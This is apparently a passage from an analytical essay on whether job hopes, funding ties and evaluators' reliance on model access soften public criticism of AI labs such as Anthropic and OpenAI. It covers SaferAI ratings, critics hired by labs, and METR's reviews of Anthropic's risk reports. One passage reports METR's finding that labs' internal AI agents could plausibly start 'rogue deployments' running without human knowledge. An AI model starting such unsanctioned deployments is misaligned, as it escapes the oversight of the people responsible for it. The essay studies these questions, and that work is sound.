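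The critics who dwelt on blame, such as Habryka and Yudkowsky, had given no sign of wanting lab jobs, while the policy researchers wrote mostly about how the new rules work. This division would be expected if job hopes lead people to cut blame and keep technical content. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, noticed the same imbalance. He asked people to read the policy and criticise it, and said he could name three significant complaints himself but expected to see none of them on X.

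Three commenters in the LessWrong thread on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* gave other reasons for mild or missing criticism, including manners, and none mentioned a job. One was astonished that people could write so much without mentioning that Amodei and Karnofsky stood to become extremely rich, and put this down to the site's custom of criticising arguments rather than people. Another wanted to ask whether Anthropic would go ahead regardless of risk, but struggled to find a wording that "doesn't sound confrontational or adversarial". A third was unhappy but thought the reasons so obvious that there was nothing interesting to write.

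Critics also had some reason to expect a harsh response. In an exchange about the first RSP, a critic doubted that the policy made clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, called this an "exceedingly lazy" take. Habryka quoted the exchange in 2026 as typical of how Anthropic's staff treated such doubts. Hubinger replied that he had been answering a question about what the text said and had never claimed that the text would stay the same. Being called lazy by someone who might later interview you is a deterrent, even if Hubinger would never have let the disagreement affect a hiring decision.

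Anthropic staff were sometimes blunter about the company than outsiders were. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the false impression that it had bound itself to pause. Thomas said that earlier statements by the company and its employees, including himself, reflected poor judgement and deserved criticism. Both men were defending the new policy, and admitting past faults can make a defence more persuasive. Still, the published comments of Painter, an outsider, contained nothing so direct about Anthropic's conduct.

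### SaferAI and the company it ranks first

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, grades how well AI companies manage risk. Its repeated scores are easier to compare than critical posts. *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* reported that Anthropic ranked first of six companies in SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024. xAI ranked last, with a score of zero out of five.

Anthropic has stayed first while its score has gone down. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports three downgrades, from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7, although those figures show only two. SaferAI's later percentages probably account for the third:

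| Rating | Original score | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| First score | 2.2 out of 5 | 44% |
| Second score | 1.9 out of 5 | 38% |
| July 2025 | 35% | 35% |
| December 2025, revised March 2026 | 34% | 34% |

The last step is too small to mean much. SaferAI also changed its method over the same period. By July 2025 it was using 65 criteria, each scored from 0% for a principle that a company's framework doesn't mention to 100% for exemplary measures, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). So the table may partly reflect a stricter test. But someone at SaferAI had complained that Anthropic's rewritten policy replaced precise thresholds with vague descriptions, which would fit a deliberate downgrade.

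SaferAI has close ties to Anthropic. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, SaferAI's main funder is Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who led Anthropic's $124m funding round in 2021 and is an observer on Anthropic's board. An Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and advises on projects including the rating method. The article also says SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy. The article's claims need some caution because its numbers are unreliable elsewhere. For example, it describes a $37.8bn pledge as "roughly seven times" $336m, when the true ratio is more than a hundred.

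In July 2025 no company got better than "weak", so the ties did little, if anything, to protect Anthropic from bad marks. But Anthropic scored 35% and OpenAI 33%, so a bias of three percentage points would have been enough to put Anthropic first. The choice of criteria could produce a bias that small without anyone changing a score. For instance, Anthropic publishes a lot about its safety work and would gain from any criterion that rewards publication.

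The Future of Life Institute also ranks Anthropic first. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Anthropic a C+, just ahead of OpenAI, but only a D for existential safety, the category covering the most extreme risks. Anthropic led the next edition too, and again no company scored above a C+, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* reported. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Tallinn also sits on the institute's board, according to its *Our people* page.

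Tallinn's involvement could also have the opposite effect from the one critics fear, because he can pay for groups that criticise a company he invested in, and their staff don't need Anthropic's approval for their salaries. A grader funded by someone with no stake in any lab would be better, but such funders are scarce. Karnofsky made a similar complaint about finding outside reviewers for Anthropic's Risk Reports. He wrote that many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing.

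SaferAI's scores show that a group with money and advice from people close to Anthropic can repeatedly mark the company down in public. They provide little evidence about job hopes in particular, because nobody has published which SaferAI staff would like to work at Anthropic, and several people shape an organisation's scores.

### How much the loud critics prove

Nobody seems to have counted publications critical of the labs by author affiliation, so people on both sides tend to cite individual researchers. Someone who doubts that hopes of a lab job soften criticism mentions Greenblatt, and someone who believes it replies that most outspoken critics never wanted such a job.

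Greenblatt is the better example for the doubters, because the usual reply doesn't obviously apply to him. He had worked with Anthropic, and people with similar backgrounds have joined it. In the discussion of RSP version 3, Barnes named 30 experienced safety researchers who had gone there, though she said she might be wrong about two or so. Nine had come from academia or nonprofits and 21 from safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A researcher in his position could therefore have had real prospects at the company. But nobody knows whether he wanted a job there, and if he didn't, his willingness to speak isn't evidence about people who do.

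Habryka, Yudkowsky and the writer of the governance post are much weaker examples. All three think, or at least argue, that Anthropic is doing something it shouldn't, and people with that view would lose little if Anthropic refused to hire them. These examples show that the AI safety field tolerates harsh criticism of labs, which matters for anyone worried about funders or friends, but not what an ambitious young researcher would write about a company she hoped to join.

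A field can look outspoken even when job hopes keep much of its criticism from being published. Suppose 200 researchers follow a lab closely. Half of them hope to work there, and 30 people in each half privately think the lab has behaved badly. Ten of the 30 without job hopes publish their criticism, but only two of the 30 with job hopes do. Readers see 12 harsh critics, several of them famous. If job hopes had no effect, ten people from each half would have published, and readers would have seen 20. Job hopes have removed 40% of the harsh criticism, but readers can't tell this from the 12 published pieces.

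The same 12 pieces would appear if fewer people had thought badly of the lab to begin with. To tell the two situations apart, we would need to know what the other researchers thought, and memories of that are unreliable. After RSP version 3 appeared, Yudkowsky said that he had been right to call the policy empty. A sceptical reader looked for an earlier statement in which he had done so and found none. He may have said it in private or somewhere the reader didn't look, or he may have remembered a general distrust of the labs as a specific prediction. His earlier opinion is hard to establish even though hardly anyone would suspect him of seeking a job at Anthropic.

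A proper count would have to start with everyone who could have commented, then record who did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine dated versions in its changelog between September 2023 and July 2026, four of them published after version 3.0. Each gave researchers who follow the company an occasion to comment. Someone could list the staff of METR, Redwood, Apollo, MIRI and the policy institutes on each date, collect what they published in the following month, and have readers who don't know the authors rate how harsh it was. Later job moves would show which staff members had been close to joining a lab.

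Even that would miss people who wanted a lab job and never got one, and it wouldn't distinguish researchers who were busy that month from those who were afraid. Asking researchers to write a private rating of each new version and keep it sealed until they next changed jobs would help with both problems. There would then be at least a dated record of Greenblatt's unpublished concerns.

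## Critics whom the labs hired

Several people have joined frontier labs at about the time they said something unflattering about an AI company, which is some evidence that labs don't refuse to hire critics. How strong that evidence is depends on what each person had said, about which company, and when. There seems to be no clear public case of a frontier lab hiring someone who had already attacked that same lab harshly, and no applicant seems to have reported that a lab turned them down for criticising it. The third part of the claim, that labs penalise critics when they hire, therefore has little direct evidence for or against it.

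### Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he eventually led the team that examined the funder's basic beliefs about AI. He left at the end of October 2025 to help Anthropic design Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the company wants its model to think and behave. On 3 November, about two weeks before he started, he explained the move in a long post called *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, which was unusually bleak about the company for someone about to join it.

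He gave a double-digit probability that the technology that companies like Anthropic are building will destroy humanity's entire future. He thought Anthropic had "a serious chance" of causing, or playing an important role in causing, human extinction or a total loss of human power. He believed that everyone who chooses to work there should face this, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. In a wiser and better coordinated world, he wrote, no company would be allowed to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) with today's knowledge of how to make it safe.

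Carlsmith had spent much of the previous year working out the most promising safety plan he could find. The plan relied on either luck or AI systems solving the problem, and he thought that nobody on track to build superintelligence, including Anthropic, had a better one. He did not think the medical and economic benefits justified the gamble, so the only viable excuse he saw for building superintelligence was that someone else would build it anyway. He warns in a footnote that people can abuse this excuse when they just want to be part of the action.

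He joined because he thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, though he was less sure than he would have liked. A lab can study frontier models directly, publish evidence of danger and support regulation with unusual credibility. He also believed that his work could be worthwhile even if the company turned out to be harmful overall. But he was wary of any hope that depended on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would severely damage its business.

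His disagreements with the company were partly about emphasis. He was much more worried than the typical Anthropic employee or leader about AI systems pursuing aims nobody intended. He thought that in the company's place he might have pushed harder for regulation and spoken more openly about the risk of losing control of AI, although he granted that Anthropic should choose carefully when to issue warnings because they carry unusual weight.

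On Anthropic's actual conduct, Carlsmith was much gentler. Most of what he said about it is in one long footnote:

- **Pushing the frontier.** Carlsmith said it would be bad if Anthropic had broken a commitment to its early investors on this. But the company had taken costly steps to hold back, which suggested to him that its reluctance was sincere, and he thought that giving up a sincere reluctance was different from breaking a promise.
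- **Changes to the RSP.** These included the weaker rule on theft that Greenblatt had criticised. Carlsmith had not studied the changes in detail and thought they might have been reasonable, but said they showed the limits of voluntary policies.
- **Secret non-disparagement agreements.** He called these bad, and said that a comment by Sam McCandlish on Anthropic's behalf had suggested a misleading picture, which McCandlish later clarified.
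- **Culture.** He had heard complaints of groupthink and overconfidence, some of which blamed the company's leaders, and planned to make up his mind once he was inside.

Someone protecting a relationship with a company might well write like this, criticizing the technology severely but the people only mildly. Carlsmith offered an innocent explanation, that he hadn't looked closely at the controversies. He also didn't make either of the statements that Habryka considered risky for grantees, that Anthropic is harming the world and that it should stop. He thought the company was probably good for the world and should not shut down on its own for now, though it might later be right for it to drop out of the race. One reader was amazed that the post seemed to fully justify not working at Anthropic and then reached the opposite conclusion.

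The case is limited evidence because Anthropic had already hired Carlsmith when he published the post. He had also shown it to the company's communications staff beforehand. Anthropic accepted a new employee saying these things in public, but it had not read them when it hired him. It probably knew roughly what to expect, since he had already published many of his core views on AI. Those views were mostly about AI in general, and a company can overlook such views more easily than an attack on its own record.

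Carlsmith also listed arguments against his own decision, and one is close to the suspicion that job hopes soften criticism. He wrote that Anthropic already employs so much of the field's talent that the concentration could end up "messing with people's willingness to speak out against Anthropic in particular". He called this concentration a real concern and said he was mostly accepting that he would add to it. He didn't explain how it would discourage criticism. People might hope to follow their friends into the company, or they might not want to criticise those friends. Still, his worry deserves more weight than a guess by someone with no stake in the matter, because he had spent years at the field's largest funder and was arguing against his own decision.

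### Permission to keep writing

Carlsmith also worried that a job at an AI company would restrict what he could say, so he settled the terms before he started. He needs Anthropic's approval for public writing about his work there, such as the design of Claude's constitution. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He informally updates the communications staff on what he plans to write about AI.

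He still expected some friction. Social pressure can discourage people from speaking even when no rule stops them, and the scrutiny that an employee's opinions about AI attract can make silence more appealing. He said that if he could no longer do roughly the public writing he wanted to do, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave.

Dean Ball got slightly broader terms from OpenAI. Ball, who had helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policy, joined the company in July 2026 to lead a new team on policy and internal governance. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) described him as a vocal critic of both the AI industry and the government. In *That Untravell'd World* (2026), Ball says that OpenAI approached him, that nobody there will approve or edit his newsletter, his posts on X or his forthcoming book, and that he would have refused the job otherwise.

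There are exceptions for confidential plans, unreleased products and lawsuits involving the company. The lawsuit exception could matter a good deal, because OpenAI's subpoenas to Encode and the Midas Project came out of a lawsuit, and Ball might have to keep quiet about a similar episode. He also expected to adjust his tone to the new role, as he had in the White House, and did not foresee stark disagreement with OpenAI's leaders.

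A lab that agrees to let an employee contradict it in public has little reason to reject applicants for having contradicted it before. But Carlsmith and Ball were both well known, and OpenAI had sought Ball out. A 25-year-old who has just finished a training programme probably can't negotiate the same freedom, and may not know it is negotiable.

Ball's case also shows why a company might avoid hiring outspoken people even if it doesn't resent them. Within two weeks of his first day, a senior Pentagon official and a key Trump adviser were attacking his views on regulation. According to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026), this could complicate OpenAI's relationship with the administration. A recruiter who remembers that episode might hesitate to hire another candidate with a large audience, even one who has never criticised OpenAI.

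### Whom the others had criticised

The table covers eight people who joined a frontier lab or its board. It counts only criticism they had made public by the time they announced the move. The severity ratings are rough judgments.

| Person and move | What they had said | Company criticised | Severity | Time between criticism and move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, MIRI to Anthropic, early 2023 | Making its models more capable increases competition between labs | Anthropic | Mild | Said in the announcement, about a week before starting |
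| Jan Leike, OpenAI to Anthropic, May 2024 | Safety had come second to products | OpenAI | Harsh | Less than a month |
| Fabien Roger, Redwood to Anthropic, 2024 | He did not endorse everything the company did | Anthropic | Very mild | Said in the announcement, a few months before starting |
| Nicholas Carlini, Google DeepMind to Anthropic, March 2025 | Publishing research had become frustrating | Google DeepMind | Moderate | Said in the announcement |
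| Joe Carlsmith, Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, November 2025 | It might help to cause human extinction and has no adequate plan | Anthropic and every other developer of superintelligence | Severe about the danger, mild about conduct | Said in the announcement, about two weeks before starting |
| Dean Ball, think tank to OpenAI, July 2026 | General criticism of the AI industry | No single company | Unclear | Unclear |
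| Ozzie Gooen, QURI to Google DeepMind, 2026 | No criticism in the announcement | None | None | Does not apply |
| Paul Christiano, US government to the OpenAI Foundation's board, September 2026 | Views on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate | The industry | Unclear | Over several years |

Leike made the harshest attack on a company's conduct, and he directed it at OpenAI, a competitor of the company that hired him. He had led safety research at OpenAI, and when he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). By the end of the month he had a job at Anthropic, as The Verge's *OpenAI researcher who resigned over safety concerns joins Anthropic* reported. He has since come to lead researchers there, and The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* identifies him as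 the manager of another senior researcher who left OpenAI.

Leike's complaint supported Anthropic's own case, so the company had no reason to mind it. Anthropic's founders had also left OpenAI, and it presents itself as the more careful of the two companies. Leike's position resembles that of the SEC lawyers who were tough on other firms' clients. Carlini's case is similar but milder. Willison (2025) noted that Carlini, an expert on attacks against AI systems, left Google DeepMind partly because he was frustrated by the friction he met when publishing his research.

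Leike's move counts against one belief that could keep researchers quiet, that no lab will hire public critics. A lab hired him almost immediately after he publicly criticized another. But he was one of the best-known safety researchers in the world, and an ordinary applicant can't assume the same treatment.

Hubinger and Roger both came from nonprofits, so they are closer to the independent researchers whom the claim is about. Hubinger had spent three years at MIRI and had already worked on a paper with Anthropic. He said that Anthropic was undoubtedly making its models more capable and that this had bad effects, but he praised it for keeping some of those advances unpublished and thought its overall strategy seemed reasonable. Having worked at the field's most pessimistic institute evidently did not rule him out, but he already viewed Anthropic fairly favourably, so the company had little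 criticism to overlook when it hired him.

Before joining Ethan Perez's team at Anthropic, Roger had talked with Perez many times. Roger said only that he might do better or more useful research there, and that he did not endorse everything the company did. A year later he planned to stay, partly because he had underestimated the value of Anthropic's internal data. But he also wanted to work more closely with his former colleagues at Redwood, including Greenblatt. Greenblatt had probably published his attack on Anthropic's security rules by then. If so, at least one Anthropic employee still wanted to work with Greenblatt after the attack.

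One commenter had worried that Roger's idea of good safety research would drift towards whatever Anthropic did, and suggested that he write down his current view so that he could later tell real learning from gradual accommodation. Roger replied that he had a long private document, which he had shared with people he trusted. After a year he felt he understood the views of AI company leaders much better, which one would expect whether he had learned or accommodated.

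Gooen's move does not test the penalty. He had founded and run QURI, a small nonprofit that made software for forecasting and estimation. He cited QURI's limited computing budget and his concern that powerful AI might arrive soon as reasons for leaving. After the announcement, he said he still had very little information about DeepMind. His departure left QURI with no full-time staff. When a lab hires from a group that small, the public can lose an independent voice even if no one softened their criticism.

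### Why a lab might want a critic

The obvious reason for the labs to hire these critics is their skill. Anthropic presumably wanted Leike for the research he could lead, and Carlsmith thought his background suited him unusually well to work on Claude's constitution. These hires are examples of the signalling effect if the labs learned of the critics' skill from their criticism, but in most of these cases they could have learned of it from ordinary research.

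A critic can also lend a company credibility. When Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, the foundation called him "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate". He had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. A board seat differs from a research job, and a director who must challenge the company may need a reputation for independence. Still, OpenAI evidently thought his was worth advertising. A researcher who, like Christiano, had past ties to OpenAI was less pleased with the appointment and said such ties had led safety researchers, including both of them, to behave with less integrity.

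Some people suspect that labs hire critics to quiet them. No public evidence shows that any lab has done this, but a job can quiet a critic without anyone intending it. Christiano, for example, advises the US government body that evaluates frontier models. Because of his board seat, he will take no part there in any model evaluation or in anything concerning OpenAI. One of the government's most experienced evaluators therefore no longer evaluates any lab's models, including those of OpenAI's competitors.

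Ordinary employees face the same thing on a smaller scale. They learn secrets they can't repeat, they are busy, and they usually own shares. Carlsmith planned to arrange his finances so that he would be comfortable leaving Anthropic or seeing its shares fall. One reader asked why he was taking shares at all, since his work might lead him to conclude that the company should not release a model.

If labs hired critics to quiet them, criticism would improve a researcher's chances of a job, and ambitious people would have a reason to criticise loudly until they were hired and then stop. This is nearly the opposite of the suspicion that hopes of a job soften criticism. But this strategy could only work for critics whom a lab considers worth quieting, and most junior researchers are not famous enough.

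### Disagreement and calls to stop

Carlsmith, Hubinger and Roger all disagreed with Anthropic about something, but none of them thought it should close. Labs may well tolerate measured disagreement and still turn away people who want them to shut down, since the job would involve helping to train models that those people think nobody should train.

These critics mostly don't apply for jobs at the labs. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, the writer always answers "No" to the question "Should I work at a frontier AI lab?", arguing that the labs' main product is research that brings dangerous machines closer. Readers who accept that argument won't apply, so their absence from the labs' staff is not evidence that the labs penalize critics in hiring.

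The critics who matter most for the claim fall between these positions. They think safety work inside a lab is worth doing and would take a job there, but they also believe the lab's leaders have misled people, and they name those leaders when they say so. None of the eight fits that description. Carlsmith came closest in his remark about the misleading picture of the non-disparagement agreements, which is one sentence in a footnote and includes the later clarification.

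### Employees who criticise their own lab

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned publicly in September 2026, writing that both companies were "gambling with our lives". *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left after four months, two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI. He was also leaving the industry, so he had no future lab job to protect (The Next Web, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Two colleagues who stayed agreed with much of what he said (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance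 of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. No public report describes Anthropic punishing either of them.

That is only partly reassuring. Hubinger also said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, and even Coxon told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. When so many staff voice such concerns, a frightening estimate of the risk is hardly dissent. An outsider who publishes one probably also risks little, but labs might treat an accusation that a named executive lied quite differently.

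Labs also have more reason to be careful with employees than with applicants. Dismissing Hubinger for that post would have made the news, but nobody would notice if a recruiter passed over an applicant who had written the same thing. The clearest documented penalty for criticism applied to departing employees. Under exit terms that OpenAI later dropped, Jacob Hilton signed a promise not to disparage the company to keep his vested shares, while Daniel Kokotajlo said he had given up his shares, according to Fortune (2024).

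### The applicants nobody hears about

A list of critics who got jobs at labs leaves out those who didn't. Labs reject most applicants and seldom explain why, so a rejected critic may not know whether the criticism mattered. Someone who suspects it did still has reason to keep quiet, because a complaint would sound bitter, would be hard to prove, and might hurt a later application. The lack of reports that labs have rejected people for their criticism is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

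Some critics may lose a chance at a lab job without ever applying. OpenAI asked Ball whether he was interested, and Gooen wrote that he had been offered the opportunity at DeepMind. If a lab finds people this way, it can penalise a critic by not getting in touch. The critic would receive no rejection, and probably no one at the lab would have consciously decided against them.

The critics whom labs have hired are weak evidence that criticism doesn't hurt an applicant's chances, because outsiders don't know how many critics applied. Suppose that 40 skilled people who have publicly criticised a lab apply to it, and that the lab hires 10% of equally skilled applicants who have never criticised it. On average, it would hire four of the critics if it didn't penalise criticism, and two if criticism halved their chances. Outsiders would see only the two or four names, and either result would look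 like proof that the lab welcomes critics.

Even the full number of applications might not show whether a lab penalizes critics. By chance alone, the lab that halves critics' chances of being hired would hire three or more of them about 32% of the time, and the lab with no penalty would hire two or fewer about 22% of the time. A penalty of this size would matter a great deal to anyone thinking of applying, but a lab could easily impose it and still hire a handful of critics.

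Labs could test whether they penalise critics by having two groups of staff grade the same applicants' work samples, with only one group seeing the names and public writing. If critics scored worse with the group that knew who they were, the lab would have found a penalty that its recruiters might not have known about. Some graders would recognise the work of people they know, since the field is small, but the test would still be better evidence than a recruiter's assurance that criticism makes no difference.

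Outsiders could take Barnes's list of about 30 experienced safety researchers who joined Anthropic, collect what each had published about the company in the two years before joining, and have readers rate how harsh it was. They could do the same for researchers with similar records who never joined. If several of the 30 had been harsh critics of Anthropic, that would be good evidence against a severe hiring penalty for criticism. If none had, Anthropic might have rejected harsh critics, or they might never have applied.

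## Whether dependence on model access softens evaluators' findings

A lab that disliked one of METR's reports could stop sharing its models with METR without changing whom it hires. The threat of losing access could soften METR's findings in much the same way as hopes of a lab job would. It is easier to study because companies and evaluators write down some of the terms of access, and METR has published a good deal about its own.

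### What a lab provides and what it can withdraw

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their internal models and read the raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers. The companies also gave METR unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast they were progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, each company decided which unpublished facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

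Anthropic has since given a METR team broader access, similar to an employee's, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team has six members, with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic says it can't publish everything outsiders would need to judge its safety work, because some of that material is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people, so evaluators read it and publish their conclusions.

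METR keeps labs' information confidential in return for model access. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which company's unreleased model METR is testing, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects the lab, but it also leaves few colleagues able to ask why a sentence was cut from a draft.

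Agreements also give companies some control over what METR publishes. Anthropic has had the right both to redact information from some of METR's reviews and to veto their publication.

A lab can also stop cooperating. In May 2024 Stein-Perlman noted in *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in early 2023, before their release, but seemed to have had no special access since. Nothing suggests that the labs were punishing METR, and it continued with other work. Gyges (2026) argues more generally in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

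Labs have less leverage over evaluators through money than through model access. METR relies on donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies, and can't take donations from frontier lab employees, though it uses large amounts of free model usage provided by the labs. Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, does accept money from lab employees. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees, and another 6% from those of OpenAI employees. METR's *Updates* announced about $71m in commitments over six months in August 2026, so METR doesn't need such gifts at the moment, but donations can't get it access to unreleased models.

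### What METR admits about its own restraint

The most direct evidence that access softens findings comes from a footnote to the summary of METR's Frontier Risk Report. METR wrote that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions along the way. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

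METR softened its findings through emphasis and omission, which it attributes to its relationships with the labs. None of the independent researchers who have spoken publicly about holding back has made a comparable admission about hoping for a lab job. Some of the softening may be ordinary editing, since a careful organisation drops weak claims, but METR did not say whether it held flattering claims to the same standard. The lack of comparisons between labs could matter more than any deleted sentence, because a company that does worse than its rivals has less to fear from a report that doesn't rank them.

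The companies could also leave the exercise silently at any point before they approved the use of their unpublished information, so readers can't tell whether another company started and withdrew. Companies also removed some interesting supporting details, and METR did not flag those removals because it judged that the details weren't important enough to its conclusions.

Still, the companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or added information in response to their comments. METR publicly concluded that all four companies' internal AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but it thought the agents couldn't yet make such deployments hard to shut down. It stood by its conclusions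 despite the compromises it had listed.

A reader commented under the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That was probably true in the spring, but in September Anthropic's chief executive publicly committed the company to embedding outside evaluators and named METR as an example. Removing METR after a harsh report would now embarrass Anthropic, so METR has more freedom than it had when any participant could leave unnoticed.

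More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that asks for evaluators to have full editorial control, protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering finding. It also asks for redactions to be temporary and limited to specific interests such as security and customers' privacy. These measures would help, but a lab could still decline to invite an evaluator back.

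### The review of Anthropic's February report

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The company reasoned that the model couldn't easily replace one of its entry-level researchers, and it treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields. Opus 4.6 and its predecessors had scored near the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

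METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, examines this argument. Anthropic had given a small METR team an internal review of the report, some results from its monitoring for faster AI research, the survey questions, and details of its follow-up with participants. METR also drew on material from an earlier review, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a different report, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

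METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Many of its reasons concerned the survey:

- **The answers were too coarse.** The lowest estimate employees could choose for whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months was "unlikely", defined as below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 45% would have given the same answer.
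- **Anthropic questioned only the worrying answers.** Five of the 16 employees first chose something other than "unlikely", and the company contacted them to clarify. METR thought employees might feel more pressure to imply low risk in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to believe that Anthropic had pressed these five hard, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges.
- **The wording pointed towards low risk.** The most important question sat in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.
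- **People judge this badly.** METR had run experiments on how AI affects programmers' productivity, and they had made it sceptical of what people report about AI's effect on their own work.

METR also objected to the argument itself, saying that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it, for example by running every experiment while humans chose the direction. It added that Anthropic hadn't explained why AI research would be automated before research in other dangerous fields, such as biological weapons, although METR thought it probably would be.

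METR published two versions of the review and recommended the original. In that version, METR objected to Anthropic's statement that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, because one of the five employees the company had contacted never directly answered the question. METR also made a minor objection that omitting the word "modest" made the survey result sound slightly stronger than it was. It left both objections out of the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. The main criticism remained in both versions, and because both are public, readers can see what METR removed and why.

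METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of people using Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. With only Anthropic's original report to go on, METR would probably have disagreed, would have asked for much more information, and might have labelled some of its objections "critical". It kept that term for flaws serious enough to make it significantly disagree with the main conclusion, and it applied the term to none of the objections it raised.

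METR needed Anthropic's continued cooperation, yet it told the public that the company had failed to make its case. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. Readers see only the reviews that companies choose not to veto, which would normally weaken this evidence. But Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly that the review was under way, so people would have noticed if it never appeared.

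The criticism was also fairly easy for Anthropic to accept. The company had invited METR to assess an argument about one kind of risk, so the review's scope did not include whether Anthropic should be building such models at all. METR recommended better surveys and more sources of evidence, which a company can adopt without delaying anything. The review also came late. METR started it on 6 March and published it on 8 May, when Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and neither Anthropic's report nor the review applied to it.

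METR got some of its best material through access. It learned about the survey's answer options, its wording and the missing answer from documents or correspondence that Anthropic had shared privately. An outsider could have complained that 16 people was a small sample, but could not have found most of the other material. Access can therefore make an evaluator more tactful and still leave the public better informed about a lab's mistakes.

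### The reviews of the August report

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next Risk Report, from August 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the older terms, which included a veto. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic made no redactions. After Anthropic commented, METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions.

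The other review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out on 5 November and drew on much more unpublished data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time from the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May METR had criticised Anthropic's argument while accepting its conclusion. Questioning one of the company's judgements about its own models, as METR did in November, is arguably more serious, because an early warning is of little use if nobody recognises it in time. METR published the November review three weeks after Anthropic announced that it had opened its offices to the METR team.

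On the same day, METR released its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast. The finding reached a national audience through an Associated Press story published by Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). It was not clearly bad news for Anthropic, which sold shares to the public two weeks later, because investors might like such acceleration even if safety researchers found it alarming.

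METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

Brinsa's comparison of the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report shows why the missing evidence matters. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, it gave a central estimate just below two and said a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more, a correction nobody could have made without access.

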